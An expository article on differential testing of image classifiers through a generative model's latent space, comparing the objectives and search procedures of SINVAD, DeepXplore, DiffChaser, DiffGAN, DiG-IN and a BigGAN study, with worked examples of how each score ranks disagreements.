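# Differential Testing of Image Classifiers Through a Generative Model's Latent Space

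## Why compare two networks on generated images

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its label for the image is the class with the highest probability. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of images in a test set (labelled images held back from training) that it labels correctly. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still label many images outside that set differently. Differential testing looks for such images by running both classifiers on the same image and reporting the cases in which their labels differ. Since about 2019, researchers have taken the input images from generative models, networks that produce new images resembling a collection of real ones.

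In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) represent an image with c colour channels, width w and height h as a point in [0,1]^(c×w×h), and a classifier as a function that maps this point to n probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. Reducing these probabilities to a label loses information. A digit classifier that gives "4" a probability of 0.51 and "9" a probability of 0.49 returns the same label as one that gives "4" a probability of 0.99. Two classifiers can therefore agree on the label when their probabilities differ greatly, or disagree when their probabilities differ only slightly. From here on, a disagreement means two different labels for the same image, and a triggering input is an image that produces one.

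### What equal accuracy hides

Accuracy measures how many images a classifier gets wrong, but not which ones. Two classifiers that are each right on 98 percent of 10,000 test images make 200 errors each. They could give the same wrong labels to the same images and never disagree, or they could misclassify entirely different images and disagree on 400.

Comparing two networks' labels image by image on a test set would expose their disagreements, but there are often few. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers with versions compressed to fit on phones and other small devices. In three pairs, where compression stored each of the network's weights in 8 bits, the original and compressed networks had the same accuracy to two decimal places. It was 97.88 and 98.81 percent for two small networks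 that read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and 91.20 percent for a larger network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. On 10,000 test images, the three pairs disagreed 9, 5 and 62 times. Tian and colleagues then took 500 test images from each dataset and kept adding noise, blur or random pixel changes to each one until the two networks gave different labels. They succeeded with every image, in each of five repetitions, after an average of 30 to 117 tries depending on the pair. A developer who checked only the original test images would conclude that compression had changed almost nothing, although small changes to those images were enough to make the networks disagree.

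Test images normally come from the same source as the training images, and classifiers with high accuracy on that source must mostly agree on it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that learns to separate pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while pictures of wild animals tend to come from photographers with professional cameras. A network could score very well by detecting traces of the camera and ignoring the animal. A second network that uses the animal might score a little lower. To find out which network is which, someone has to show them a wild animal photographed with a phone, because more photographs from the same source would not reveal the difference.

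Comparing two classifiers matters most to people who must choose between them. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes an organisation with several classifiers available for one task, perhaps from different suppliers who used different architectures and training data, all with similar accuracy on the available test set. A developer also needs this comparison when replacing a classifier with an updated version that scores better overall but may have become worse on a particular kind of image.

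### The oracle problem and differential testing

When a classifier is tested on images outside its test set, somebody must decide whether its answers are right, because new images lack the labels that people supplied for the test set. In software engineering, an oracle is whatever a tester uses to recognise a wrong or suspect output, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. People can serve as the oracle, but Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, call the labelled data that such testing demands costly and labour-intensive to acquire. An automatic search can also generate images much faster than anyone can label them.

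Engineers who test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, had faced the same problem long before. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. Nobody knows what a random program should print without working through it by hand, so McKeeman gave the same program to several compilers and compared the results. If one result differs from the others, it may indicate a bug. Computers can run a huge number of these tests, and people need to examine only the few where the results differ.

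Csmith, a later tool, uses the same idea to find compiler bugs. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) states the rule that if the two outputs are unequal, one of the compilers is wrong. McKeeman had already noted two limits. The C standard leaves some constructs open, so two compilers can differ and both be correct, and the method misses any error that the programs under test share. Both limits also apply to images. If an image has exactly one correct label, two different labels mean that at least one classifier is wrong. But a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no single correct label, so two classifiers can disagree about it without either being wrong. Differential testing also misses errors when both classifiers give the same wrong label.

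Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought the method to neural networks. Their program takes a seed to which all the classifiers under test give the same label c, picks one classifier F_j at random, and changes the image x so as to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \; - \; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c].$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that classifier k assigns to class c, and λ₁ sets how strongly the objective pushes the chosen classifier away from c. The other classifiers keep the old label while F_j's probability for c falls, until the labels differ. DeepXplore decides how to change the image by computing the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. This calculation needs the networks' internal weights, so DeepXplore is a white-box method. A second term in its objective rewards images that activate neurons no earlier test had activated, just as a software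 test can aim to run lines of code that earlier tests missed.

Unrestricted changes to the pixels would soon produce images that no camera could take, so Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: altering the lighting, covering one small rectangle, and scattering tiny black rectangles like dirt on a lens. They tested 15 networks on five datasets, two of which contained malware and harmless files instead of images. They found thousands of wrong outputs, taking less than a second on average to find each one on an ordinary laptop. One network, which steered a car, correctly turned left on the original road photograph but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

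DeepXplore works best on networks that differ a good deal. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for disagreements between a network and its compressed version, which behave almost identically. A classifier's decision boundary is where its label switches from one class to another in the space of images. Compression moves this boundary very slightly, and the two networks disagree only in the narrow region between the old boundary and the new one. Close to a boundary, a classifier's scores for the two leading classes are almost equal. DiffChaser therefore makes a population of noisy copies of the seed image, keeps those with the smallest gap between the two leading scores, mixes and mutates their pixels, and repeats until the networks disagree on one of them. It is a black-box method because it needs only the networks' outputs.

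With 100 seeds and two minutes for each, DiffChaser found a disagreement from every seed when at least half of the weights had lost precision, and from 82 to 95 percent of seeds when only one weight in a hundred had. DeepXplore found disagreements from at most 21 percent of seeds in the same trials. Xie and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on the kind of network pair they had designed DiffChaser to test, so it is weak evidence about which program is better in general. Even without compression, converting networks to Apple's CoreML format for phones produced disagreements from 85 to 100 percent of seeds, probably because the two platforms round numbers differently.

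### Triggering inputs are not adversarial examples

A triggering input differs from an adversarial example, although both can come from altering an image slightly until a label changes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that one classifier gets it wrong. A triggering input involves two classifiers, and a tester can recognise it without knowing the right answer.

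If two classifiers disagree on an image with one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, and Golan and colleagues point out that the image is therefore an adversarial example for that classifier. But an adversarial example for one classifier may fool the other in the same way, in which case they agree on the wrong label.

The figure that later papers cite for how often this happens comes from Tian and colleagues. They used two standard attacks, FGSM and CW, to make adversarial examples for three compressed MNIST classifiers, and counted how many also made the compressed network and its original disagree. The average was 18.6 in 10,000, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues repeat as 18. That is under 0.2 percent, and only two to four times the rate among ordinary test images for the two compressed MNIST networks described earlier, which may not have been among the three attacked. Ordinary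 attacks are therefore almost useless for finding differences between such similar networks. But Tian and colleagues call the trial a preliminary exploration, and a compressed network behaves so much like its original that whatever fools one tends to fool both. Two classifiers with different architectures and training data probably share fewer weaknesses, so an attack on one might make them disagree far more often.

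An attacker who changes an image must also assume that its true label stays the same, which is safe only if the change is tiny. A larger change may turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then outputs "8" is correct. A search for disagreements between two classifiers does not use the true label, so it can move any distance from the seed. Someone has to judge only the final image to determine which classifier was wrong.

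### Why searching pixels disappoints

That freedom is of little use if the search ends in visual noise. People would recognise only a tiny fraction of all possible 28 by 28 greyscale images as digits, and most of the rest look like television static. Classifiers label static too, often with high confidence. If a search can go anywhere in pixel space, nothing keeps it among the recognisable images, and there are many more ways to leave them than to stay.

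Golan and colleagues observed this when they compared nine MNIST classifiers in pairs. For each pair, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until one classifier labeled the image as, say, a 7 and the other as a 3. For most pairs of ordinary classifiers, which learn only to map images to labels, people could see no digit in the resulting images. Even a network trained on many non-digit images still detected digits in the noise.

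Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack to make a classifier's labels stable under small changes, helped somewhat. When one network in the pair had undergone a certain form of it, traces of real digits appeared. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues found the intended categories easier to make out for the adversarially trained networks than they had been on MNIST, while ordinary pairs again produced images with no visible object. However, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), including Golan, note in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that in the earlier work people still often could not recognise the images when both classifiers were adversarially trained.

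Such an image shows that both classifiers can be confident when there is nothing to recognize, but it doesn't help a developer choose between them, since neither is likely to be given that image in use. McKeeman had the same problem when testing compilers. Digital used seven grades of test program, from random strings of characters, which seldom got past the compiler's first stage, to programs resembling those people actually write. Developers dismissed bugs from odd inputs by saying "Nobody would do that." Kang and colleagues similarly object that when DeepXplore causes an error by altering patches of pixels, it is unclear how to fix the error or whether it matters. McKeeman's solution was a better test generator, and generative models offer one for images.

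### Searching a latent space instead

The generator is the part of a generative model that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The latent space is the set of all such vectors.

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which maps an image to a latent vector, and a decoder D, the generator, which maps a latent vector to an image. Training adjusts both to reproduce the training images, and keeps the latent vectors close enough together that a vector drawn at random usually decodes to a plausible image.

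A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator takes a vector of random numbers, called the latent vector, and sometimes a class. BigGAN, the model in the 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues, takes 128 random numbers and a weighting over 1,000 classes, and returns a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels (49,152 values). A plain GAN has no encoder, so it cannot directly convert a real photograph into a latent vector.

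A latent diffusion model starts from random noise, usually with a text prompt. A network removes the noise over many steps in the compressed space of an autoencoder, whose decoder then turns the result into an image. A search can vary the starting noise, the numerical form of the prompt, or both.

With any of the three, the search changes the latent vector, the generator makes the image, and the classifiers see only the image. For MNIST digits, searching the latent space helps mainly because most of its points decode to something like a digit, while most points in pixel space do not resemble one. It also shrinks the search space modestly, from 784 pixels to 400 latent entries in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

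Interpolation, the gradual passage from one image to another, makes the difference visible. To go from image i₀ to image i₁ in pixel space, one mixes the two values at each pixel (a, b) as t runs from 0 to 1:

$$i_t[a,b] = (1-t)\, i_0[a,b] + t\, i_1[a,b].$$

In latent space one encodes both images, mixes the latent vectors, and decodes the mixture:

$$i_t = D\big((1-t)E(i_0) + tE(i_1)\big).$$

For a 1 and a 7 with t at one half, the first formula overlays both digits at half strength. The second tends to give a single figure with a partial top stroke. At t = 0, the second formula returns D(E(i₀)), the autoencoder's copy of the first image, which is close to the original but seldom identical. Kang and colleagues followed both paths inside a classifier by recording its neurons' activations and plotting them in two dimensions. The pixel path went straight through regions with few training images.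 Little of the latent path lay in those regions, and more of it lay where real images were dense.

Kang and colleagues also ran the same search in pixel space and in latent space. The target was a set level of surprise, which measures how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images, and a candidate's fitness was its distance from that target. Starting from a random point, the program added a random amount to one entry at a time and kept the change if the fitness improved. The two final images they print have the same fitness, but the one from pixel space has no overall structure, while the one from latent space looks like a digit. So a good fitness score doesn't guarantee a usable image, and the choice of space can affect whether the search produces one. This is thin evidence, because it is a single pair of images, judged by eye, from a search guided by one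 classifier. It doesn't show how often a latent search succeeds when two classifiers guide it in different directions.

Better support comes from Reznik and colleagues, who searched BigGAN's latent space for disagreements between four adversarially trained classifiers and showed the resulting 1,008 images to 60 people. The images did not always look natural, but the majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 85 to 87 percent of the time. Participants had only two labels to choose from, so this agreement does not mean they would have named the object unprompted. Still, the images were much more recognisable than the static that pixel search produced. A generator makes recognisable images likely but does not guarantee them, so a tester still has to check each image's validity.

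Kang and colleagues' *SINVAD* is an early description of a search that combines these ideas. They asked whether one can move through a generator's latent space, comparing two networks' outputs along the way, and find images that reveal a meaningful difference between the networks. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer had already used a generator for this purpose in *Differencing Neural Networks*, a 2019 poster. They drew random images from a GAN and kept those on which two networks gave different outputs, and in a second version they retrained the GAN to favour such images. Kang and colleagues left the generator unchanged and searched for the latent vector, with an objective that keeps the image near its seed while pushing the two classifiers' outputs apart.

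In a small trial, they compared their own nine-layer network with VGG-19, a well-known larger network, on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. They printed a handful of the images on which the two networks disagreed. One had a grey background, and they suggested that if many such images turned up, a tester might infer that one of the networks has trouble with grey backgrounds. They did not count these images, and they called their results "far from conclusive".

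## Scoring how far two networks disagree

Search methods score each candidate image using the probabilities that the two classifiers return, and keep the candidates with the best scores. The formula for the score is called the objective. Comparing only the predicted labels would give the search little guidance, because accurate classifiers agree on most generated images, and matching labels don't show which image came closest to a disagreement. With the same generator and classifiers, one objective may lead to images that the classifiers label differently with high confidence, and another to images on which both have low confidence. Some objectives can even give their best score to an image on which the classifiers agree.

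### Staying close to a seed

Kang and colleagues start from a seed i₀ and look for a similar image on which the classifiers N and N′ differ. Their score for a candidate image i, where lower is better, is

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = N'(i_0) \\ m\,|E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$m = 2 + N_p(i)[c] - N'_p(i)[c], \qquad c = N'(i_0).$$

N(i) is the label that N gives to the candidate, and c is the label that N′ gives to the seed. N_p(i)[c] and N′_p(i)[c] are the probabilities that N and N′ assign to class c for the candidate. E is the encoder of the variational autoencoder, so |E(i) − E(i₀)| is the distance between the candidate and the seed in latent space.

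The infinite score rules out every candidate that N still labels c. Among the rest, a candidate scores better the closer it is to the seed. It also scores better if m is small, which happens when N assigns a low probability to class c and N′ assigns it a high one. The difference between the two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so m lies between 1 and 3. Kang and colleagues add the 2 to keep m positive. If m were zero, distance would not affect the score, and if m were negative, candidates farther from the seed would score better.

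As printed, the formula does not guarantee a disagreement. It compares N's label for the candidate with N′'s label for the *seed*, and never checks which label N′ gives to the candidate. Suppose both classifiers label the seed "4", and the search has found two candidates:

- On one, both classifiers have switched to "9", and each gives "4" a probability of 0.05. Then m = 2 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 2. At a latent distance of 2, the score is 4.0.
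- On the other, N says "9" and gives "4" a probability of 0.1, while N′ still says "4" with a probability of 0.9. Then m = 2 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. At a latent distance of 4, the score is 4.8.

The search keeps the candidate with the lower score, on which the classifiers agree, and drops the real disagreement. Better probabilities would not always prevent this, because m is never below 1. An agreement with m = 2 therefore scores lower than every disagreement more than twice as far from the seed.

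This is likely to happen when, along a fixed direction from the seed, N′ changes its label before N does. The classifiers then disagree for a stretch, but the score is infinite there because N still assigns class c. The score becomes finite only once N has also changed its label. By then both classifiers may have the same new label, so the formula can accept an agreement after rejecting a real disagreement. If N changes first, the score is finite while N has left class c and N′ has not, so the search can find a real disagreement.

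The repair is one extra condition:

$$f(i) = \infty \quad \text{if } N(i) = N'(i_0) \ \text{ or } \ N(i) = N'(i).$$

This removes every agreement. It still rejects disagreements in which only N′ has changed its label, but a tester can find those by running the search again with the two classifiers swapped.

The fault may lie only in the printed formula. Kang and colleagues describe the search as finding images that make the networks diverge, and their printed examples do have different labels. Their program may have included the missing check, or they may have selected the disagreements afterwards. The longer article on the same method by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, does not settle the matter because it leaves out the comparison of two networks and keeps only a version of the score for one. Anyone who rebuilds the two-network search from the published formula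 should add the check.

### Near-ties as an artefact of the score

The score for one network, N, is simpler. It is infinite if N gives the candidate the same label as the seed, and otherwise it is the latent distance |E(i) − E(i₀)|. The best possible candidate is therefore the nearest image that N labels differently, which lies just across N's decision boundary. Such an image is called a near-tie because its two highest probabilities are almost equal.

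Kang and colleagues measured how close these images come to a tie by taking the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. For 10,000 images generated for MNIST, the gap was 0.06, against 0.996 for ordinary test images. For 10,000 images generated for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format, it was 0.13, against 0.92. For 200 images generated for ImageNet-32, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it was 0.04, against 0.20. The difference is smaller for ImageNet-32 because the classifier was already unsure about many ordinary photographs.

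An earlier check by Kang and colleagues supports this. They repeatedly switched off random neurons in the MNIST classifier, and this slight damage was enough to change its answer on the generated images. The standard deviation of its probabilities, summed over all classes, was 0.75 on those images and 0.14 on test images.

With two networks, the distance term still pulls the candidate back towards N's boundary, while m pulls it the other way. In a near-tie, where N gives class c a probability of 0.49 and N′ gives it 0.51, m is 1.98. In a firm disagreement, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, m is 1.10. The first value is 1.8 times the second, so the search will replace the near-tie with the firm disagreement only if the latter is less than 1.8 times as far from the seed. Kang and colleagues did not measure the gaps between the networks' probabilities in their two-network trial, so it is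 unknown how often the trial ended in near-ties.

If nearly all the triggering inputs from such a search are near-ties, the tester cannot conclude that the two classifiers differ only on borderline images, because the search would have returned near-ties even if confident disagreements lay somewhat further out. The tester also cannot assume that confident disagreements exist, because some pairs, such as the compressed networks and originals that DiffChaser compares, may have hardly any disagreements except near-ties. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to repeat the search with an objective that rewards confidence.

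### A bonus for different labels

DiffGAN, the program of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, has no seed and no distance to minimise. It starts from random latent vectors and looks for images on which the two classifiers' probabilities are far apart. For a latent vector z, it computes

$$D(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(Y_1(k) - Y_2(k)\big)^2} \; + \; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the labels differ} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

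Y₁(k) and Y₂(k) are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to class k on the image generated from z, and n is the number of classes. The square root is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, and a higher score is better.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues add the 1 because distance alone says too little about labels: two classifiers can be far apart and still have the same favourite class. They intend the bonus to place every triggering input above every other image. It does, and the proof is short. Let p and q be two lists of probabilities whose largest entries, a and b, belong to the same class. No entry of p exceeds a, and the entries add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most a. In the same way, the sum of the squares of q is at most b. When the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, the shared top class contributes ab and no other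 term is negative, so the total is at least ab. Therefore

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2 - 2\sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; a + b - 2ab = 1 - ab - (1-a)(1-b) \;<\; 1.$$

An image on which the labels agree always scores below 1, and an image on which they differ never does.

A fixed bonus smaller than 1 would not work for every number of classes. Suppose one classifier is certain of a class, and the other spreads its probability almost evenly over all n classes but gives that same class slightly more than the rest. The distance between them is then close to √(1 − 1/n), which is about 0.95 for ten classes and 0.9995 for a thousand.

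The proof also depends on the choice of distance. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say they preferred the Euclidean distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, because it takes less computation. A better reason is that the divergence has no upper limit even when the labels agree. With two classes, the lists (0.6, 0.4) and (0.999, 0.001) have the same top class and a divergence of about 2.1. Even with a bonus of 1 for differing labels, many real disagreements would score lower than this pair.

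Putting every disagreement first has a cost. Take two images and three classes:

- On the near-tie, the classifiers return (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). The distance is 0.07 and the labels differ, so the score is 1.07.
- On the confidence gap, they return (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.55, 0.25, 0.20). The distance is 0.49 and the labels agree, so the score is 0.49.

The near-tie scores more than twice as high, although the two classifiers give it almost the same probabilities. Whether it should rank higher depends on how the classifiers will be used. If a system acts on the label and ignores the probability, only the near-tie makes a practical difference. If the system instead refers an image to a person whenever the top probability is below 0.9, it refers the near-tie with either classifier but refers the other image with only one of them. The choice of classifier then matters only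 for the image with the lower score.

Among images that the two classifiers label differently, DiffGAN's score is higher when both classifiers are confident. If they return (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the distance is 1.20 and the score is 2.20, compared with 1.07 for the near-tie. However, the program saves every triggering input it finds, whatever the score, so the collection also includes near-ties. A tester who wants only firm disagreements has to sort the collection by distance afterwards.

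DiffGAN computes a separate diversity score by measuring the pixel distance between the candidate and the most similar image in a representative subset of the triggering inputs already found. This stops the search from returning the same image repeatedly, but it does not measure how far the classifiers disagree.

### One class, two probabilities

DiffGAN's score treats all classes alike. A tester may instead want to know about one class in particular, for example what one classifier accepts as a "wooden spoon" and the other does not. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search the inputs of a latent diffusion model for an image x that maximises

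$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x).$$

Here f and g are the two classifiers, y is a class chosen by the tester, and p_f(y | x) is the probability that f assigns to y on the image x. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches 1 when f assigns y a probability of 1 and g assigns it a probability of 0. Swapping f and g changes the search to one for images that g assigns to y and f does not.

The same difference appears in older objectives. DeepXplore's formula reduces to it when there are two networks and λ₁ is 1, except that DeepXplore takes the class from the seed. Kang and colleagues' m equals 2 minus this difference, with N′ in place of f, N in place of g, and c in place of y. DiG-IN's version is new in that it uses the difference alone, without a seed to stay near.

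As a result, the score reverses DiffGAN's order. With the first class as y, the near-tie scores 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the confidence gap scores 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. DiG-IN's score depends on the shift in probability and includes no bonus for a change of label, so near-ties score low, but images on which the networks agree can score high. Suppose f gives y a probability of 0.95, while g gives y 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over hundreds of classes. The score is 0.65, but y is still the top class for both. Only a score above 1 − 1/n guarantees that the labels differ, because with n classes a class can come top with barely more than 1/n of the probability. That threshold is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.999 for a thousand. Real classifiers seldom spread their probability so evenly, and in one of Augustin and colleagues' comparisons g's probability for y fell to zero. Still, a tester should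 compare the labels directly and not infer a disagreement from the score.

A more serious gap is that the score does not depend on whether the image shows y, so f's confidence in y raises it just as much when f is wrong as when f is right. The search starts from a text prompt that names the class, "a photograph of a" followed by its name, but can move away from it. The formula also does not specify what g should answer instead. In one case the search produced empty wine glasses, which f labelled "goblet" and g labelled "red wine", and Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong. This freedom is useful to a tester looking for unexpected mistakes, but a high score cannot show which classifier made the mistake.

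A search that follows gradients, as DiG-IN does, can raise the score through faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, even when a diffusion model generates the images. To guard against this, Augustin and colleagues cut 16 random crops from each generated image, add a little noise to each crop, and average their scores. An object visible in most of the crops therefore raises the average much more than a pattern that works only at one exact position or scale.

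### A class for each classifier

If the tester names a class for g as well, the objective can require confidence from both sides. Reznik and colleagues choose two different classes, A for classifier f and B for classifier g, and minimise

$$L = -\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x).$$

f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to A on the image x, out of all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and g(B | x) is the probability that g gives to B. Each term is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. L is therefore close to zero only if each classifier is nearly certain of its own class.

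The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 improves L by 0.69, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. This helps with 1,000 classes, because one of the target classes may have almost no probability at the start of a search. A plain difference or distance would barely change as that probability first rose from near zero.

L rewards confident contradictions, but it does not guarantee a disagreement either, because a very high probability from one classifier can make up for a low one from the other. Reznik and colleagues deal with this after the search. They accept an image only if f gives A more probability than B, and g gives B more than A. They then rank the accepted images by

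$$C = \min\{f(A \mid x),\; g(B \mid x)\},$$

the smaller of the two target probabilities, so that an image ranks only as high as its less confident classifier allows. The next table applies the scores to the near-tie, the confidence gap and the confident contradiction described above, with the first class as y and A, and the second as B.

| Image | Do the labels differ? | DiffGAN's D (higher is better) | DiG-IN's difference (higher is better) | L (lower is better) | C (higher is better) |
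|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident contradiction | Yes | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Near-tie | Yes | 1.07 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.45 |
| Confidence gap | No | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.25 |

All four scores rank the confident contradiction first and differ only on the other two images. L ranks the confidence gap above the near-tie because 0.95 × 0.25 is greater than 0.45 × 0.45, even though the classifiers agree on the confidence gap. C reverses that order. The acceptance rule then removes the confidence gap because the second classifier gives A a higher probability than B.

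Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, among them lion, race car and container ship, which make 56 ordered pairs of A and B. For each of the six pairs of classifiers and each pair of classes, they ran the search eight times from different random starting points and kept the three accepted images with the highest C. Some combinations yielded fewer than three, so 17 of the 1,008 images came from additional runs. Keeping the best three from eight runs favours confident contradictions more than taking the first accepted image from a single run would.

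The acceptance rule compares only A and B, so it can still accept an image on which the two classifiers agree. Suppose f gives A 0.30, B 0.003 and some third class 0.40, while g gives B 0.30, A 0.003 and the same third class 0.40. The rule accepts the image, yet both classifiers label it as the third class. Reznik and colleagues report that the classifiers gave their target classes an average probability of 0.99 on the images they display, but they calculated this after leaving out every class except A and B. The image just described would also reach 0.99 by that calculation. Such cases are probably rare, because L is computed from the full probabilities, so a strong third class worsens it, and because the search gave BigGAN a class weighting made up of only A and B. Requiring C to be above 0.5 would exclude them entirely, since each classifier would then give its own class more than half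 of the probability and no other class could come top.

The restriction to A and B creates another easy way to get a low L. A generator given a mixture of two classes can produce a hybrid with features of both, and L will be low if f responds to one class's features and g to the other's. Such a hybrid may show which features each classifier relies on, even if people cannot tell what the image depicts.

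### What each objective requires

Each of these objectives uses probabilities, so none works unchanged with a service that returns only a label. DiG-IN's formula needs only probabilities, but Augustin and colleagues' search also needs gradients, which makes it a white-box method. None of the formulas measures whether a person would recognise the image.

| Objective | Seed | Target classes | Gradients | Easy solutions that can score well |
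|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance times m, Kang and colleagues | Yes, and an encoder | None to choose; c comes from the seed | No | Both classifiers switch to the same new label; near-ties close to the seed |
| Euclidean distance plus 1, Aghababaeyan and colleagues | No | None | No | Near-ties, which outrank every agreement |
| Difference for one class, Augustin and colleagues | No; random noise and a prompt | One | Yes, for the search | g is less confident than f but gives the same label; images that do not show y |
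| Sum of negative logarithms, then the smaller probability, Reznik and colleagues | No | Two | No | A third class comes top for one or both classifiers; hybrids of A and B |

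## Searching the latent space

The search procedure decides which latent vectors the generator turns into images for the objective to rank. This affects how many images the two classifiers must process and the variety of disagreements the tester finds. During the search, all the procedures below vary only the generator's input. Most use the classifiers' outputs to choose the next vector, but two generate their images before running the classifiers.

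### Breeding variants of a seed

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. Kang and colleagues apply one to the latent vector of a seed:

1. Draw a seed i₀ at random from the test set and encode it as the latent vector E(i₀).
2. Make the first population by adding noise to that vector, with a separate standard normal number for each entry.
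3. Decode each vector into an image, run both classifiers on it, and compute the score.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest scores.
5. Cross over pairs of survivors: cut both vectors at the same position and join the first part of one to the second part of the other.
6. Mutate the results by adding a little noise, and return to step 3.

The noise in step 2 is large. For MNIST the latent vectors have 400 entries, and a vector of 400 standard normal numbers is about 20 units long (the square root of 400), about as long as a latent vector drawn at random. The first candidates may therefore look quite unlike the seed, and the distance term in the score has to draw later generations back towards it. Starting far from the seed helps because if N gave every candidate the seed's label, all of them would score infinity and the algorithm would have no basis for selection.

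Evaluating each candidate requires decoding it, encoding the resulting image to measure its distance from the seed, and running each classifier once. Kang and colleagues do not state the population size, the number of generations or the number of disagreements in their two-network trial, so its yield is unknown. Each search looks for the best-scoring image near one seed, so a tester who wants varied disagreements has to repeat it from many seeds.

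### Two objectives and no seed

DiffGAN, a program by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, looks for many different disagreements in a single run. The search needs no seeds, but the GAN needs training images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues assume that the tester cannot obtain the classifiers' training data, which is common when a supplier sells a finished network, so they train the GAN on the test set plus five altered copies of each image: rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, and with different brightness. They train it repeatedly with different settings and keep the version whose images are statistically closest to real ones. They use this GAN for every pair of classifiers for that dataset.

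The search starts from 100 latent vectors of 100 numbers each, with every number drawn at random between −1 and 1. In each generation, 90 percent crossover and 10 percent mutation rates control how the program makes new vectors from old ones. Crossover turns two parents, V₁ and V₂, into two children:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+\beta)V_1 + (1-\beta)V_2\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\beta)V_1 + (1+\beta)V_2\big].$$

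The random number β sets how far the children lie from their parents. At β = 1 the children are copies of the parents, below 1 they lie between them, and above 1 they lie beyond them on the same line. Mutation adds a small random change to individual entries. The program generates an image from each vector, runs both classifiers on it, and saves every disagreement in an archive.

The search must then choose 100 vectors for the next generation using two scores, the divergence D(z) from the previous section and a diversity score. Adding the scores together would require deciding how to weight them. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives, doesn't need weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose candidate A has divergence 1.9 and diversity 0.1, B has 1.2 and 0.4, and C has 1.1 and 0.3. B dominates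 C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. NSGA-II puts all the candidates that nothing dominates (here A and B) in a first group, those that only the first group dominates in a second, and so on. It fills the next generation group by group. When a group is too large to fit, it keeps the candidates whose scores are farthest from those of their neighbours, so that the survivors cover a range of trade-offs between the two objectives.

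For the diversity score, the program measures the cosine distance from each candidate to the nearest of a few representatives of the archive, which soon holds tens of thousands of images. To choose the representatives, it compresses the archived images to fewer dimensions, groups similar ones with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, and takes the most typical member of each group. A kind of image that scores well early in the run therefore scores badly once the archive contains a group of such images, and the search has to find other kinds.

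Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the value of the second objective, diversity, by removing each objective in turn on two pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured the diversity of the disagreements by the volume they span in the feature space of another network, VGG16. This measure has no natural unit, so its values are meaningful only relative to each other. On the first pair, the search found 109,146 disagreements with a diversity of 739 using divergence alone, 80,700 with a diversity of 2,397 using both objectives, and 14,538 with a diversity of 2,656 using diversity alone. Adding the diversity objective to divergence reduced the number of disagreements by about a quarter and more than tripled their diversity. Results were similar on the second pair, with 90,811 disagreements and a diversity of 893 for divergence alone, and 62,596 and 2,396 for both. The combined search is the better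 choice for a tester who wants to know how two classifiers differ, because thousands of near-copies add little information.

For comparison, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used DRfuzz, a program that looks for images that an old version of a network labels correctly and its update does not. DRfuzz starts from seed images and alters them with a set of mutation rules, most often using the rules that have already produced varied finds. It rejects images that a GAN's discriminator classifies as unrealistic. The researchers modified it to keep every image on which the two networks disagreed, regardless of which network was right.

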